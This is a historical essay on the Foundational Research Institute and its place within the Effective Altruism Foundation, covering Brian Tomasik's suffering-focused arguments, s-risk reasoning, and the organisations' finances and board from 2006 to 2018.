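# The Foundational Research Institute inside the Effective Altruism Foundation

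## Brian Tomasik's essays and the founding of the institute, 2006 to 2014

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a project that researched ways to reduce suffering in the long-term future. Brian Tomasik, an American essayist who was then a software engineer at Microsoft, started it with others in July 2013. Two Swiss associations paid for research with FRI in its early days. From 2015 their successor, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), ran the project alongside a fundraising scheme for poker players and an animal advocacy campaign. FRI changed its name to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020. CLR is now an independent charity in London, while EAF ceased operations in 2025, according to CLR's *Transparency* page.

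All these bodies belong to the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. Lucius Caviola, a co-founder of EAF, writes in *Effective altruism* that the movement's central question is how to do the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists give away a fixed share of their income, often to charities that evaluators such as GiveWell rate as unusually cost-effective.

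Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give preventing suffering special or overriding weight. On the strictest of these views, reducing suffering is the only moral aim. Milder ones also count happiness, but for less. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. The term was not yet settled when FRI was founded. This definition comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published three years later, but Tomasik had been writing about such risks since 2011.

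### From utilitarianism to suffering

Tomasik describes the origins of his website, now called Essays on Reducing Suffering, on one of its pages. In 2003 his high-school English teacher had the class write 500 words a week, usually on a philosophical topic, and he kept writing after the school year ended. In June 2006, aged 19, he wrote to the philosopher David Pearce with questions about Pearce's *Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. Pearce replied, "how can I encourage you to get a website?" and soon reserved a domain name for him. Tomasik learned enough HTML to put his essays online.

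Until 2006 Tomasik was what he calls a very ordinary utilitarian, along the lines of Peter Singer. He wanted to maximize the balance of happiness over suffering, so he thought it a moral priority to bring new happy beings into existence. He changed his mind that year after thinking about how bad the worst experiences are, reading more of Pearce, and meeting a friend who held that no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. He came to believe that happiness did not compare with something like torture. The change matters a great deal for how one thinks about the far future. An ordinary utilitarian would consider a galaxy full of mostly happy minds a triumph, but someone who thinks that nothing makes up for torture may consider it a catastrophe if even a small fraction of those minds are in agony.

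In 2008, on a friend's advice, Tomasik changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". He no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism, and he thought "utilitarianism" was a dirty word in many circles, whereas almost everyone is in favour of reducing suffering. He also looked for common ground in the essays he wrote around the time of FRI's founding. The site's readership was still small in 2013, at about 145 unique page views a day.

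### The argument FRI inherited

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik argues that total suffering will probably increase if humans or their descendants colonise space. He made major updates to the essay in March and October 2013 and last revised it in 2019, so some of its details may date from after the institute's founding.

Tomasik first asks who will be in charge. Human values could lose out to agents that compete better, or people could build an artificial intelligence (AI) with a goal that humans would find pointless. He doubts that there is a moral truth, which some people expect a superintelligence to discover and act on. He adds that a superintelligence might know such a truth and not care, just as plenty of brilliant people know what farm animals go through and eat meat anyway.

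Even if people do stay in control, they might spread wild animals by terraforming planets or seeding life around other stars, and most wild animals die painfully soon after birth. They might use the energy of whole stars to run simulations detailed enough to contain creatures in pain. They might also come to depend on what Tomasik calls suffering subroutines, parts of a large computation that resemble the brain's pain processes closely enough to count as suffering. There are bound to be other possibilities that nobody has thought of.

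Space travel could reduce suffering too. Pearce has imagined "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve animals on other planets. Tomasik replies that nobody has found any such animals, and that many people would rather leave alien habitats alone. His stronger argument is that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that harvested the rest could run vastly more minds than biology does now, so unless suffering among those minds was extremely rare, total suffering would rise even if the rescuers saved every wild animal within reach. He puts the chance that colonisation causes more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. This figure is a personal judgement, not based on a model, and it doesn't count happiness, so someone could accept it and still favour colonisation.

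What if aliens would colonise the same region later, and do it more cruelly? Tomasik runs the numbers on this. Say that colonisation under human values causes 0.5 units of suffering and colonisation by aliens causes 1, and let P be the probability that aliens come if humans stay at home. Staying at home then costs P units in expectation, and humans should go if P is above 0.5. However, humans might lose control of their own expansion. Let Q be the probability of that, and suppose the result would be as bad as the alien version. The expected harm of going is now

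Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0.5,

which comes to 0.75 when Q is one half. Going is better only if P is above 75%, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that sure of aliens nobody has seen. He concedes that other inputs would reverse the result, and gives this as a main reason for his uncertainty about the whole question.

A common objection to this pessimism is based on "option value". People know very little at present, so it seems safer to keep civilisation going and let better-informed descendants decide. They can stop expanding if expansion turns out to be bad, and if it turns out to be good they may find ways of reducing suffering that nobody can imagine today. Tomasik answers that an option has little value if the people who hold it will misuse it. He thinks most people would use a huge new source of computing power to run more minds, some of which would suffer terribly. This is a fair reply, but it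 rests on the same guess about human motives as the 70% estimate, so it isn't separate evidence. Tomasik does write that future people who reflected carefully and pooled every moral argument would see the case for reducing suffering if it really was the most compelling view, but he doesn't expect the future to go that way.

Tomasik thinks that even people who accept the argument so far should not fight space colonisation. He expects somebody to develop the technology whatever he does, and those who do to end up with most of the power. Opponents would have a tiny chance of complete victory, but a decent chance of getting much of what they want by accepting colonisation in return for precautions against suffering. Such a bargain would also be better than stopping colonisation in the 30% of cases where it turns out to reduce suffering. And a hostile campaign could make "suffering reducers" a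 despised group, when almost everyone already agrees with them that suffering is bad. Tomasik at first resisted this reasoning, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman.

In July 2013, the month FRI was founded, Tomasik (2013) worked out the bargaining side in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay that grew out of a conversation with Caviola. He imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. The deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, with all its pain, while the animal welfarists want to end suffering in the wild, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if each has a 50% chance of winning, the race is worth 50 to each of them.

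Now suppose the two sides negotiate. The ecologists care more about the diversity of species, and about big, majestic animals, than about the number of termites. So the welfarists offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists will miss least, and to keep some of every species. They also offer robot animals and simulations that do not suffer. Both sides find this about 60% as good as winning outright, so each gets 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50. Both gain because each gives up things that matter less to it than to the other. If their values were exact opposites, any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other, and they would have nothing to trade.

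Tomasik also considers sides of unequal strength. In his example, the best available deals follow the curve E = 100 − W²/100, where W is the value to the welfarists and E the value to the ecologists. The welfarists have only a 20% chance of winning a fight, so fighting is worth 20 to them and 80 to the ecologists. Many deals beat fighting, and he chooses among them with a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, (W − 20) × (E − 80). That deal gives roughly 34 to the welfarists and 88 to the ecologists. The weaker side does better than it would by fighting but still gets much less than half. Tomasik acknowledges that such bargains come down to "might makes right".

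There are conditions on all this. An agent for whom the value of a brain grows with the square of its size would rather gamble, because half the matter in the universe would give it only a quarter of the value. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Enforcement looks to me like the harder problem in his scheme,

 because ordinary deals rely on courts, or on the prospect of dealing with the same people again. A faction that had won everything would face neither. Tomasik admits that compromise is much harder to secure in the "wild west" of AI development, and calls the search for arrangements that would hold there an urgent area of research. Toby Ord's later paper *Moral Trade* has the same idea on a household scale: Paul gives up meat, which he sees nothing wrong with, and in return Victoria sends several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty.

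### The founding

On 11 July 2013 Tomasik opened a poll on Facebook to name a new organisation that would research future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The Center on Long-Term Risk dates the founding to the same month. The institute's web domain was registered on 30 August, and in October Tomasik left Microsoft, where he had worked on search rankings for Bing since 2009, to concentrate on research. The institute had no expenses in 2013 because volunteers did all the work. The Internet Archive first captured its website on 21 April 2014.

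Tomasik is the only founder whom the evidence firmly identifies. He writes in his résumé that he "cofounded" FRI and in a short biography that he "helped to start" it, but he names no partner in either, and CLR's own record doesn't list one. The likeliest candidates come from the Swiss circle that soon supported the institute. One is Adriano Mannino, a philosopher whom the Effective Altruism Foundation describes as its co-founder and the main creative mind behind many of its activities. The Parmenides Foundation's profile, *Adriano Mannino*, lists him as a co-founder of three non-profits, in human rights, animal rights and AI safety. The last could be FRI, but the profile doesn't give its name, and his role in founding EAF doesn't show that he helped to found FRI. Caviola, whose conversation with Tomasik led to the essay on compromise, may also have been a co-founder, but the evidence doesn't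 establish this either.

### The Swiss associations and their money

GBS Switzerland was an association in Basel and the local chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German humanist foundation. Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH) was a second association in the same city. Much of their work was regranting, which means collecting donations and passing them on to other charities. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effective Altruism* page lists the charities that its joint project with GBS Switzerland supported, including GiveWell, the Against Malaria Foundation and Animal Charity Evaluators.

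The associations also ran their own projects. Sentience Politics launched political initiatives for more vegetarian and vegan meals in public cafeterias. GBS Switzerland and professional poker players founded Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which asked players to donate part of their winnings. About 50 players had joined within months of its launch in July 2014. Volunteers and staff ran student groups in Basel, Bern and St. Gallen, held two three-day camps and published around 70 blog posts in 2014.

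In 2013 about 70% of expenses went out as grants to other organisations and about 25% to Sentience Politics, by the Effective Altruism Foundation's account. That left roughly 5% for everything else. The next year's accounts are the first with a separate line for research:

| 2014 allocation | CHF | Share of total | Share without grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | 494,935 | 62.2% | – |
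| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 14.1% | 37.5% |
| Movement building and operations | 110,894 | 13.9% | 36.9% |
| REG | 47,812 | 6.0% | 15.9% |
| Research | 29,204 | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| Total | 795,369 | 100% | – |

These figures show how the two associations allocated donations, which may differ from what they had spent by the end of the year. Both associations appear in the accounts because EACH obtained tax-deductible status a little earlier. Some large early donations therefore went to EACH, which hired some of the staff, and both associations paid for the same projects. Almost all of the research money, CHF 28,895, came through GBS Switzerland.

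Research received 3.7% of the total, or 9.7% of the CHF 300,434 that remains when grants are excluded. On either measure it was the smallest item in the budget. The second percentage better reflects the associations' own priorities, because the grants were largely the donors' decision. Donors could name the charities they wanted to support, and the board fulfilled all of those wishes. Using only the first percentage to compare years can mislead, because it also depends on how much donors gave to outside charities. Had they given half as much to those charities in 2014, the research share would have risen from 3.7% to 5.3% with no increase in research funding.

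CLR reports that FRI had expenses of USD 28,422 in 2014. The Swiss figure of CHF 29,204 is in a different currency and measures allocated donations rather than expenses. It also covers slightly different work, since the Swiss research line included *Crucial Considerations*, a blog that the Effective Altruism Foundation lists as a GBS Switzerland project and Timelines lists as one of FRI's. Adding the two figures could count some money twice, because the accounts do not show how much of FRI's spending came from the Swiss donations.

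Whatever the exact sum, it was too small to support much of a staff. By his own account, Tomasik raised FRI's entire budget for 2015 and then hired its first full-time employee.

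## One project among several in a new foundation, 2015 and 2016

### A foundation and a club

In the second half of 2015 the Swiss groups behind FRI moved their work from two associations, GBS Switzerland and EACH, into one foundation, EAF. EAF's charter dates from 24 July. In October the *EA Newsletter* (2015) reported that GBS Switzerland was taking the EAF name and setting up a hub in Berlin. GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF in November and has been inactive since. EACH ended on 15 December.

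Members of a Swiss association can vote to change its course, but a foundation has no members. Its board manages assets set aside for a purpose, under state supervision. A federal authority in Bern supervised EAF, whose purpose was to improve the lives of as many sentient beings as possible, using scientific methods. The charter lists poverty reduction, animal suffering, international cooperation and responsible approaches to future technologies as particular concerns. FRI's research fitted the last of these, but the charter does not rank them, so the board had to decide how much each would get.

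The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Financial Statement 2016* for FRI, which EAF and CLR both list among their records, describes FRI as both a project of EAF and "a recognized club in Switzerland". "Club" is evidently a translation of *Verein*, the German word for an association. That form would have allowed FRI to hold money and sign contracts itself, but EAF managed all its finances, and the board, auditor and supervisor named in the statement are all EAF's. The statement gives no founding date for the club, so the club may be younger than the institute.

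FRI is two years older than EAF, so two accounts of its origin cannot be literally true. CLR now writes that it "began as a project" of EAF, and EAF writes on its projects page that "we founded" it in 2013. CLR also credits GBS Switzerland and EACH with carrying out its activities in 2015. EAF's "we" probably includes its predecessors, since EAF also writes that it founded REG in 2014.

That explanation fits REG better than FRI. GBS Switzerland helped to set up REG, whereas the first known step towards FRI was Tomasik's Facebook poll. In its summary of 2014, the Effective Altruism Foundation says GBS Switzerland did research "in collaboration with" FRI, which makes FRI sound more like a partner than a department. Most likely, Tomasik and others started FRI and the Swiss groups gradually absorbed it. It had its own line in their accounts for 2015, and by 2016 it was formally a project of the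 new foundation.

### The other projects

REG raised $160,000 for charities in the second quarter of 2015. After its success with poker players, it was trying to do the same in professional gaming and fantasy sports. Sentience Politics filed ballot initiatives in 2016 for primates' rights in Basel and vegan menus in Lucerne. It also began expanding abroad that year, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017*. EAF used the heading "Outreach" for its work promoting effective altruism in the German-speaking countries through conferences, local groups, press work, and advice on careers and donations.

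EAF also continued the regranting that its predecessors had begun. Its *Our plans for 2017* reports that the foundation raised $586,400 for effective charities from January to September 2016. About 70% of this ($409,550) was for global poverty projects, $90,200 was for animal activism, and $82,450 was for AI safety.

FRI was the one project whose main product was research on the distant future. Tomasik argued in *My Donations Past and Present* that people who want to reduce suffering should study the basic questions for several years before focusing too much on concrete activism. He was unsure whether many conventional approaches did more good than harm. He thought vegetarian campaigning, for example, was positive on balance, but he worried that it might lead people to support wilderness preservation, and with it the suffering of wild animals. Sentience Politics was campaigning for vegan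 meals at the time, so EAF was funding both a campaign and research that might one day count against it. Funding both is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget between them.

### Tomasik and the first staff

GBS Switzerland introduces Brian Tomasik as the director of FRI in a profile on its website, and calls him "our researcher" in a February 2015 post there. Directing FRI may not have been a full-time job, because he also worked as a software engineer at FlyHomes that year.

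Tomasik doesn't name the first full-time employee he hired for FRI. One possibility is Simon Knutsson, who worked at GiveWell in 2010, later chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, and then became a researcher at FRI. Tomasik was also on that board, so the two may well have known each other. Another possibility is Kaj Sotala, who received one of the Future of Life Institute's first grants for AI safety research, announced in July 2015. Timelines places Sotala at FRI in its entry on the grant, but it was written around 2018 and may be giving a job he took later. The evidence doesn't show whether either of them was the first hire.

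Personal contacts probably mattered. Tomasik had spent a year and a half running free Google advertisements for several organisations. In *Brian Tomasik on charity*, he recounts concluding in September 2015 that the advertisements had not brought any of them a major donor or a promising future employee. One reason he suggests is that the best people tend to know one another already, which makes networking more effective.

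The date of his change from director to adviser is unclear. EAF still counted him among FRI's researchers in 2017. In a text he last revised substantially in May 2018, he calls himself a co-founder who volunteers for the institute, and a note of June 2022 describes him as an adviser to CLR. His résumé lists organising and advising FRI under a single entry that begins in 2013, so he may have been an adviser in some sense all along and stopped being the director as others took over the work.

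### The 2015 accounts

FRI cost CHF 72,261 in 2015, or 6.5% of the CHF 1,119,338 that the two associations and the new foundation spent in total. Grants to other charities made up 65% of that total. Excluding these grants, FRI's share was about 18.5%, just behind REG at 19.2%. Sentience Politics had 28.7% and outreach 33.6%.

Research made up 9.7% of the budget in 2014, so FRI's share had nearly doubled, although the two years' figures are not strictly comparable. The increase may also not have been the Swiss groups' choice. If Tomasik raised the whole budget, as he writes, the associations may have done little more than receive the money and pay the bills. The accounts do not name donors, so they cannot be used to test his claim.

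GBS Switzerland paid CHF 64,039 of FRI's expenses, and EACH paid the remaining CHF 8,222. EAF paid for none of this work. In its first months, it spent money only on grants to other charities. The 2016 accounts are the first to show EAF's board choosing between FRI and the other projects.

### How the board divided the money in 2016

Some donors tied their gifts to one project, but unrestricted gifts, which the board could allocate, came to more than twice as much. EAF reports both kinds for each project, along with other income such as exchange-rate differences. All amounts here are in Swiss francs, and some totals are off by a franc or two because of rounding.

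| 2016 income | Unrestricted gifts | Restricted gifts | Other income | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | 438,622 | 52,394 | 75,563 | 566,579 | 39.4% |
| Outreach | 279,592 | 50,672 | 49,906 | 380,170 | 26.4% |
| Sentience Politics | 90,630 | 134,687 | 31,560 | 256,877 | 17.9% |
| REG | 69,073 | 134,621 | 31,244 | 234,938 | 16.3% |
| All four | 877,918 | 372,375 | 188,273 | 1,438,566 | 100% |

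The board gave FRI half of the unrestricted money, more than it gave any of the other three projects and over 50% more than it gave outreach. Donors who chose a project themselves directed only 14% of their gifts to FRI, compared with 36% each to REG and Sentience Politics.

The board probably cared more about FRI than EAF's supporters did. At least two members had a close interest in the research. Lukas Gloor, on the board from 2015, and David Althaus, who joined in 2016, wrote the paper on s-risks that FRI published in September 2016. But the board's view of how effective each project was is only one of three reasons it gives for how it divided the money.

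Another factor is donors' preferences. A donor could make an unrestricted gift and still let the board know that they were giving mainly because of FRI. Some of the CHF 438,622 may therefore reflect what donors wanted, but EAF does not report how much.

The board also considered room for more funding, meaning how much extra money a project could put to good use. This could lead it to give more to a project with plans to expand than to another it thought equally valuable. In its plans for 2017, EAF expected to put most unrestricted gifts into outreach and FRI because Sentience Politics would probably not grow much further. It advised anyone who wanted to support Sentience Politics to restrict their donation.

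EAF warned donors that if they earmarked money for one project, it might shift the resources this freed up to another. Suppose donors had earmarked a further CHF 100,000 for FRI in 2016 and given that much less in unrestricted gifts. The board could have cut its own allocation to FRI by the same amount, leaving every project with the same income. FRI's share of the unrestricted money would have fallen from 50% to about 44%, even though the board's priorities had not changed. The last column of the table is therefore a better guide to the outcome the board accepted. FRI still ranks first there, but with 39% of the income instead of half.

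### A surplus larger than the year's spending

FRI's operating expenses in 2016 were CHF 245,154, more than three times the previous year's spending but only 43% of its income. For comparison, EAF's provisional budget for all its work in 2017 was around CHF 1 million.

Payroll cost CHF 105,020, enough for a few modest salaries at most, and contractors cost another CHF 33,002. Travel and accommodation together cost CHF 55,675, over half as much as payroll, while rent was only CHF 5,760. This spending roughly fits a small group of researchers who worked in different places and met at workshops and conferences, though the statement doesn't list staff or trips. In early January 2017, the *EA Newsletter* (2017) announced three new FRI articles, on why altruists should prioritise AI, backup goals for AI systems, and value lexicality, the view that some values take absolute priority over others.

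The income in the financial statement adds up to the same CHF 566,579 that EAF gives on its transparency page, but the two documents classify it differently. The statement lists nothing under "externally restricted donations", even though donors had restricted CHF 52,394 to FRI. Perhaps EAF's bookkeepers used that heading only for gifts with a narrower purpose within FRI. The statement also counts as donations about CHF 74,000 that the transparency page lists as other income, which makes it hard to know how much of FRI's money came from people who meant it for FRI.

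After bank fees, currency losses and a few exceptional items, FRI finished the year with a surplus of CHF 315,703. If the board had divided the unrestricted money in the same proportions as the restricted gifts, FRI would have received about CHF 124,000 of it instead of CHF 438,622, and would still have covered its costs for the year with about CHF 600 to spare. The additional money therefore paid for none of FRI's work in 2016. If the board was considering FRI's room for more funding, it must have been thinking of later years, unless much of the money arrived too late to spend.

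Saving this much was in line with EAF's general policy. Its fundraising targets for 2017 included reserves for 12 months, and FRI's surplus would have lasted about 15 months at the 2016 rate of spending, or less if FRI hired more researchers. EAF described its projects as sharing a "collective budget" and managed all of FRI's finances, so the board could also have moved the money to another project that needed it more.

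## New leadership and the turn towards s-risks, late 2016 to 2017

### A new management and a smaller staff

EAF changed its executive management at the end of 2016. Around the same time, its co-founder Adriano Mannino resigned as president of the board and left the board, as the Effective Altruism Newsletter reported on 5 January 2017. EAF attributed his resignation to strategic differences with the management, his plans to concentrate on research and writing, and possible conflicts of interest with new projects he wanted to co-found. It didn't explain the strategic differences, but it stressed that both sides still shared the goal of reducing the suffering of all sentient beings, so they probably disagreed about how to pursue it.

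The new management took over a staff that had doubled within a year, from about 12.5 to 25 full-time equivalents (FTE), counting two half-time jobs as one. The new managers concluded that the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had grown too fast, without enough long-term planning in some areas. In its plans for 2017, EAF had already admitted that it had taken on too many activities, and that a petition in Berlin had started months late because nobody in Sentience Politics had clear responsibility for it.

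A year later EAF was down to 18.5 FTE. Making Sentience Politics independent accounted for half of the fall, a little over three full-time jobs. The new management had dropped that project's expansion abroad in early 2017, and in June it announced that the project would split. The Swiss political campaigns kept the name. The research on animal advocacy became the Sentience Institute, which EAF supported with a grant of $60,000. Research on wild animal suffering stayed at EAF as a side project with its own donors. Sentience Politics had been one of the two projects donors favoured most in their restricted gifts, so its departure also meant that FRI had one less project to compete with for the foundation's attention.

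EAF also began calling itself a "project incubator" instead of a "think tank". This meant it would start and run projects, and write policy papers only when an unusually good opportunity came up. The foundation's official purpose, which EAF quoted in FRI's financial statement for 2016, includes the term "think tank", so the new label described a change of strategy within the same legal purpose. Management also loosened its control over the projects and found that decisions came faster.

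At the same time, EAF gave all its projects a common direction. Its charter had ranked no cause above the others, but its new vision was a world "without extreme suffering", with special attention to preventing s-risks. EAF divided its outreach work into Community and Philanthropy. Under its plans for 2018, Community would count how many people changed their careers to work on s-risks or to earn money for such work, and Philanthropy would give special priority to charities that improved the long-term future. FRI's research was meant to improve the career and donation advice that all of EAF's projects gave.

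Outsiders may not have noticed the turn towards s-risks, because about 90% of the donations that EAF passed on through its tax-deduction service in 2017 still went to charities fighting poverty. EAF's staff also found at conferences that many people didn't know which projects belonged to the foundation, or why.

### Researchers on the board

FRI's financial statement for 2016 lists EAF's eight board members as of June 2017. Information about their links with FRI comes from EAF's annual review, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page and the 2016 paper on s-risks, which Timelines lists under Althaus's and Gloor's names.

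| Board member | Joined | Known link with FRI |
|---|---|---|
| Lukas Gloor, president | 2015 | Wrote for FRI in 2016 and 2017 |
| Jonas Vollmer, vice-president | 2015 | Co-founder |
| Thomas Metzinger | 2015 | None |
| David Althaus | 2016 | Co-wrote FRI's paper on s-risks |
| Ruairí Donnelly | 2016 | None |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 2017 | Researcher, 2016 to 2018 |
| Max Daniel | 2017 | Spoke at conferences for FRI |
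| Tobias Baumann | 2017 | Researcher |

Vollmer and Tomasik are the only founders of the institute named in these records. Vollmer later became its co-executive director, but there is no evidence that he did research for it.

Two of the five board members who had joined by 2016 had written for FRI. All three who joined in 2017 worked for it, so people who had produced FRI's research or presented it in public now held five of the eight seats. Board members served without pay, but they could still have drawn salaries as researchers.

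Five board seats were enough to decide how much unrestricted money FRI received. That is an obvious conflict of interest, but the newcomers can't have started the board's preference for FRI, because FRI had already received half of the unrestricted gifts for 2016. A board that cared about s-risks would probably look for new members among the few people who studied them, and those members would then strengthen the board's interest.

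EAF also sought advice from FRI's researchers more formally, surveying them in the first half of 2017 on fundamental strategic questions to help set priorities for the whole foundation. It reports no similar survey of the people who ran its fundraising or community work. In its review of the year, EAF listed the survey among its mistakes because it had taken a lot of time and may not have been worth it. EAF still found the results useful, and FRI expected to run shorter surveys in future. The review doesn't include the answers, so it is hard to tell whether they changed any decision.

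### The claims about the world

The case for putting s-risks first combines several claims about the world with a moral claim, so someone could share all the researchers' expectations about the future and still reject their ethics.

In *S-risks*, a talk to effective altruists in Boston, Daniel (2017) warns against concluding that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do just because they are the worst risks. Daniel does define them as the worst, because they would affect the most beings and be among the most severe for each of them. But it would make no sense to work on a risk that had no chance of happening or that nobody could reduce. The case for prioritising s-risks therefore also depends on claims about probability, tractability (how much difference people can make) and neglectedness (how little others are doing).

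The scale of suffering could be enormous even in a future that most people would call good. In their 2016 paper, Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only one in ten billion would be unhappy, but there would be roughly a hundred trillion times as many unhappy individuals as humans who have ever lived.

Daniel thinks s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. They depend mainly on two technologies, superintelligent AI and digital minds that can suffer, and they don't require anyone to be cruel. People might create huge numbers of digital minds that couldn't tell anyone they were in pain. An AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, might cause suffering through the kinds of simulations and subroutines that Tomasik had described. Rivals might also cause suffering to force each other to give in.

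Althaus and Gloor add that only one such scenario has to come true, and that people tend to underestimate the chance of at least one event out of many. Ten independent scenarios with a 3% chance each would give a 26% chance of at least one happening. But the real scenarios are not independent, because most of them assume that computer programs can suffer and would fail together if that is false. FRI's views on consciousness were already being criticized at the time. Timelines lists a July 2017 post in which Mike Johnson argued against the institute's type-A materialism, the view that once science has explained everything a brain does, nothing about consciousness is left to explain.

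Neglectedness is much easier to establish. Daniel knew of no other effective altruist organisation that focused explicitly on s-risks. Some AI safety work at places such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California probably reduced them too, but only as a by-product.

Tractability is the weakest of these claims. Althaus and Gloor compare creating a vast, happy future without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye, and suggest that steering away from whole classes of terrible outcomes could be easier. The analogy is plausible, but it doesn't identify anything that works. Daniel gives the toy example of a superintelligent AI that shuts itself down after 1,000 years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would end any suffering the AI was causing. For the present, he could point to parts of AI safety and policy, international cooperation, and more research. He claimed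 only that reducing s-risks was "at least minimally tractable", and thought that the best methods were probably still undiscovered.

### The moral premise

Nearly everyone agrees that suffering is bad, but people disagree about how much happiness it takes to make up for it. Althaus and Gloor call this amount a person's normative exchange rate. They argue that preventing human extinction is good by a person's values only if the future's expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than that person's exchange rate.

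Suppose the future will contain 50 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Someone who thinks one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering should be glad if humanity survives, but someone who requires 100 units should think survival makes things worse.

However, they would agree again if the forecast were optimistic enough. Some well-known effective altruists had privately put the ratio at a million to one, and at that ratio even the person who requires 100 units would welcome survival. Althaus and Gloor think this figure is far too high, because nobody can rule out unforeseen ways for things to go wrong. They accept that the ratio is above one, and plausibly well above it, for someone who weighs extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally.

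In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2018) calls a moral view downside-focused if in practice it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. He estimates that a view clearly qualifies if it treats reducing extreme suffering as about 100 times, or perhaps 1,000 times, as important as creating the best possible happiness. At lower ratios, whether it qualifies depends on other details of the view.

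Gloor uses a thought experiment to show what such a view implies. In 10% of possible futures, life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now. In another 10%, space colonisation goes badly wrong and fills the universe with suffering. One project could turn every future of the first kind into a paradise. Another could reduce the chance of the second kind from 10% to 9%, with life on Earth continuing as it is now in that 1% instead.

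Gloor leaves the amounts of suffering open, so let the suffering in an Earth-bound future be 1 and the suffering in the colonised one be N. The paradise project prevents 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 units in expectation, and the other prevents 0.01 × (N − 1). The second project prevents more suffering whenever N is above 11, and N would be vastly larger for a disaster on a cosmic scale. This calculation leaves out the happiness in paradise, so somebody who gives that happiness a lot of weight could still prefer the first project, especially if the paradise could spread to other galaxies.

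The main objection to FRI's priority is that if people who care about both happiness and suffering control the future, the happiness they could create would probably far exceed the suffering anyone today could prevent. Even someone who gives suffering somewhat more weight might therefore do better to ensure that humanity survives and flourishes. Althaus and Gloor call this a valid concern, but reply that it covers only how much is at stake. They add that the value of extra work also depends on tractability and neglectedness, and that both may favour s-risks.

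People with strongly suffering-focused values hardly need the reply. Everyone else has to rely on it almost entirely, and it depends on the claim about tractability, for which FRI had the least evidence. I think the argument justified a small research institute better than it justified a large movement, because research was the obvious way to find out whether anything could be done. In CLR's later introduction to the subject, *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni is also cautious, writing that reducing s-risks "could be a candidate" for a top priority.

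Gloor, like Tomasik, is largely unconvinced by the option-value argument. He argues that if careful, compassionate people end up in control, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. Relying on option value therefore leaves the problem to future generations in the one case where precautions matter least. He grants that option value counts for something, for instance because later generations may discover considerations unknown today.

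None of these authors wanted to oppose efforts to keep humanity alive. Like Tomasik, they favoured compromise with people who hold other values, and AI safety was the natural place for it. An AI that gave weight to suffering would avoid causing it needlessly, which would be good on almost any view. But Gloor worries about near misses. An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible might misunderstand the instruction and fill the universe with minds that suffered, which could be worse than what an AI with a random goal would do. He therefore recommends methods that guard against the worst failures first.

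FRI's other publications in 2017 were mostly philosophical or theoretical. Gloor wrote about tranquilism, a theory according to which reducing suffering takes precedence over creating happiness. Oesterheld wrote about how agents in different universes might cooperate because they reason alike. Kaj Sotala published an article in the journal *Physica Scripta* on how quickly artificial superintelligence could develop.

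### The budget for 2018

In December 2017 s-risks were part of EAF's vision, and FRI's researchers had a majority on its board. The provisional budget for 2018 was more evenly divided:

| Project | Budget (CHF) | Share | FTE | Reserves (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | 318,188 | 33% | 5–9 | 16 |
| Community | 268,571 | 28% | 3–4 | 11 |
| Philanthropy, including REG | 229,664 | 24% | 3–4 | 11 |
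| Wild-animal research | 137,257 | 14% | 2.5 | 1 |
| Total | 953,679 | 100% | 14–19 | 11 |

FRI was the largest project, but it had only a third of the money and, even at the top of its range, would have had just under half of the staff. Its planned budget was 30% above its 2016 operating expenses. Excluding wild-animal research, which had separate donors, FRI's share was 39%, almost exactly its share of EAF's income in 2016. The changes of 2017 had given FRI's ideas much more influence over the foundation, but had not increased the institute's share of the foundation's budget.

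EAF also estimated that FRI needed the least additional money of its projects, at CHF 60,000, compared with CHF 160,000 for Community and CHF 130,000 for Philanthropy. REG, once a major fundraising success for the foundation, had little room left to grow because it was already well established in poker and its attempts to copy the model in fantasy sports, professional gaming and finance had failed. EAF now planned to put more effort into advising wealthy donors.

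It is less clear how many researchers FRI expected to keep. EAF wanted universities to do more of the work on s-risks, so it expected some of FRI's researchers to leave during 2018 and continue their research at universities, while others might join FRI. FRI would connect researchers around the world and keep working on questions that were not well suited to universities or industry. Oesterheld left in 2018 and is now a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University.

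## The research project becomes the organisation, 2018 to 2026

### One budget for everything

From 2018, EAF no longer kept separate accounts for FRI and instead recorded the institute's finances under a wider heading, "EAF core". Late that year, it also stopped accepting gifts for particular projects, with exceptions only for large donations. Other donations now supported all of the foundation's work, including FRI and charitable giving by poker players.

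Earmarking had never given donors much control, but it did show their preferences. In 2016 little of the restricted money had gone to FRI, and after 2018 nobody could repeat that comparison. By then EAF may not have learned much from small donors' preferences anyway, since a very small number of people supplied 80% of its funding.

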